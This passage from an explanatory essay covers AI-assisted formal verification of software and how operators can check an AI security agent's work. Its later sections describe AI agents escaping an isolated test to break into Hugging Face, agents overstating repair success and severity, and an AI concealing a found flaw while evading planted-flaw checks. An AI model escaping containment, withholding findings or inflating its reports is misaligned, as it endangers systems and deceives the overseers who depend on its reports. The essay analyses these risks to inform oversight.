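Android still has many flaws. *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a December 2026 update fixed 85, including two that could have let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification can rule out more than memory errors. It requires an exact statement of a property the program should have (a specification) and a mathematical description of what each instruction does (a model). A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program always has the property, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step.

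For the photo viewer, the property might be that no file makes the program write outside its buffer. With the patch installed, the proof has two cases. A caption of 64 characters or fewer fits, and the viewer rejects a longer one. The proof covers every possible file, whereas a fuzzer that has tried a billion files has tested only those. Without the patch, nobody can complete the second case, because a caption of 65 characters makes the statement false. Trying to prove that the program is free of the flaw can therefore reveal the flaw.

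Verification used to take too much work for most software. In the best-known example, proving seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, partly because nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof. A proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes,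 with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. If a library had a bug that broke the property, someone had to fix the bug before the property could be proved. Claude found and drafted fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

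Once a library has such a proof, its maintainers no longer need to predict which memory error an attacker might use. This is a strong reply to Zhuo and colleagues, but it is weaker for existing code, where searching for a proof also produces findings. A thief who copied the records of Claude's failed proofs might have obtained hundreds of these findings.

### What the guarantees leave out

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may eventually depend on proving that software has no vulnerabilities rather than on racing to patch them. Galois sells formal verification, which produces such proofs. Much current software is a long way from having them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies widely used projects of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates, and predicts that even those will take a lot of resources. The Linux kernel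 has tens of millions of lines. A proof also applies to only one version of a program, so programmers may have to repair the proof whenever they change the code.

Claude's proofs also apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the x86 chips in most servers and desktop computers. OpenNET notes that they do not cover programs that do several things at once, libraries loaded while a program runs, or hardware faults. Others have begun to extend the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the behaviour of a whole x86 program running on Linux.

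A proof can also establish the wrong property. Suppose the photo viewer's specification assumed that captions never exceed 64 characters. The original viewer would satisfy that specification despite its flaw, because the assumption excludes the files an attacker would use.

AI systems make mistakes like this when they write specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a system translating a deliberately false statement into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct result is 45. The system added a condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so a checker will accept a proof of any conclusion from that assumption, including 51. In another study the paper cites, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal statements passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for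 a verification company, so they have an interest in showing that clients still need experts, but the example is easy to check by hand.

For this reason, people still have to review what a proof rests on. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the checker takes as given. The checker would reject a proof that contained a mistake, but a mistake in the 26,000 lines could go unnoticed. People therefore have to read only those lines carefully, about one for every 250 the agents wrote.

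Proofs about code and memory-safe languages also don't prevent flaws in design or configuration. The attack on HAWK would still have worked against a program proved to implement the scheme exactly as designed, because the weakness was in the design. The web service that let one customer delete another's project could have had the same flaw if it had been written entirely in safe Rust. A proof about a server's code won't help if its administrator leaves the default password in place.

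Many of these mistakes break a rule that the programmers never wrote down, for example that customers may delete only their own projects. A proof can exclude such a mistake only after someone has stated the rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

Stating the right rule requires imagining what an attacker might do. Before researchers published Spectre, people could have proved that a program never revealed a password and still been wrong, because the usual models of a processor left out the feature that Spectre exploits. Defenders therefore need some of an attacker's knowledge, but they need it once for each class of attack, whereas searching for individual flaws requires it again for every flaw. The people who decided that libraries should never write outside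 their buffers knew about decades of attacks, but they didn't need to know about the bug in libexpat.

### Checking an AI defender's work

Most software is neither written in a memory-safe language nor formally verified, so defenders will keep using AI to find its flaws one at a time. A system that can find serious flaws in important software has much of the knowledge needed to attack it, and the leading models can also write exploits. To prevent harm, operators therefore have to rely on the system's aims, limits on what it can access, or checks on its work, rather than on a lack of ability.

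Limits can fail. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents in an isolated security test had got out and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, using a previously unknown vulnerability that nobody had asked them to use.

How much a check can do depends on what the system reports:

| What the AI system reports | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a flaw" | Run the proof of concept | Exaggerated severity |
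| "This patch works" | Run the tests and known attacks | Another way in, or a new flaw |
| "This property holds" | Run the proof checker | A badly chosen property |
| "I found nothing else" | None that is cheap | A flaw it found and did not report |

Confirming a flaw is usually quick, but judging its severity takes longer. In its May 2026 update on Glasswing, Anthropic described an assessment of 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Outside firms did nearly all of the assessment. The assessors confirmed 90.6 per cent of the findings as real flaws but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Patches need more scrutiny because agents overstate their success at repair and tests catch only the problems their writers thought of.

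A flaw that the system found and did not report is much harder to detect. If the photo viewer's company receives an empty report, the viewer may have no flaws, the system may have missed them, or it may have withheld one. The company could plant flaws and count how many the system reports. Suppose it plants 100, and an honest system has a 50% chance of finding each one. The number found would typically vary by about five either way, so a system that found 50 and reported 49 would look normal. The system might also recognise the planted flaws and report all those it finds, while concealing a real one.

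A second AI system may find vulnerabilities that the first concealed, but a difference between their reports is weak evidence of concealment. The three models in Echo's test had few findings in common, though nothing suggested that any of them was hiding something.

Logs help more when the search leaves traces. If an agent makes a photo that crashes the viewer and reports nothing, a reviewer can see the crash in the log. But an agent that notices the missing comparison while reading the code may never run anything, so reviewers would have to find the flaw themselves to know that the agent had withheld it.

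Formal verification can avoid this problem in some cases. If the company requires a checked proof that the viewer never writes outside its buffer, the system can't conceal a flaw that causes such a write, because no valid proof would exist for a viewer with that flaw. The company has to trust the specification, the model and the checker, but not the system's report. For design flaws that nobody has thought to exclude, the company must still trust the system or search again.

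### Bug-finders that need little trust

All this may exaggerate the danger of a system that only looks for bugs. Happe and colleagues describe a traditional fuzzer's output as "inert findings". A fuzzer can reveal a flaw but can't act on it. An AI agent that runs in a container without internet access and reports only to the maintainer is much closer to a fuzzer than to a hacker.

On this view, even an agent that hides a flaw does limited harm. If it cannot tell anyone else, the maintainer is no worse off than before the search, unless they trust the clean report and stop looking. A false report wastes time but doesn't create a vulnerability. The maintainer can therefore use the agent without knowing its aims, as long as it stays contained and people check its findings.

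This seems right for a narrow search, but keeping it narrow may be hard. An agent needs to run programs to test suspected vulnerabilities, and Happe and colleagues point out that an agent's possible effects, unlike a fuzzer's, are open-ended. They also expect companies to prefer fully autonomous systems to ones that wait for human approval. Review was already the bottleneck in Anthropic's scans of open-source software, which gives maintainers a reason to let agents write, test and release patches on their own.

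Each of those steps requires more trust. An agent that only reads the photo viewer's code can at worst leave existing flaws in place. If the agent also writes the patch and sends it to every user overnight, it can add a new flaw, and millions of people may install the patch before anyone has read the change.
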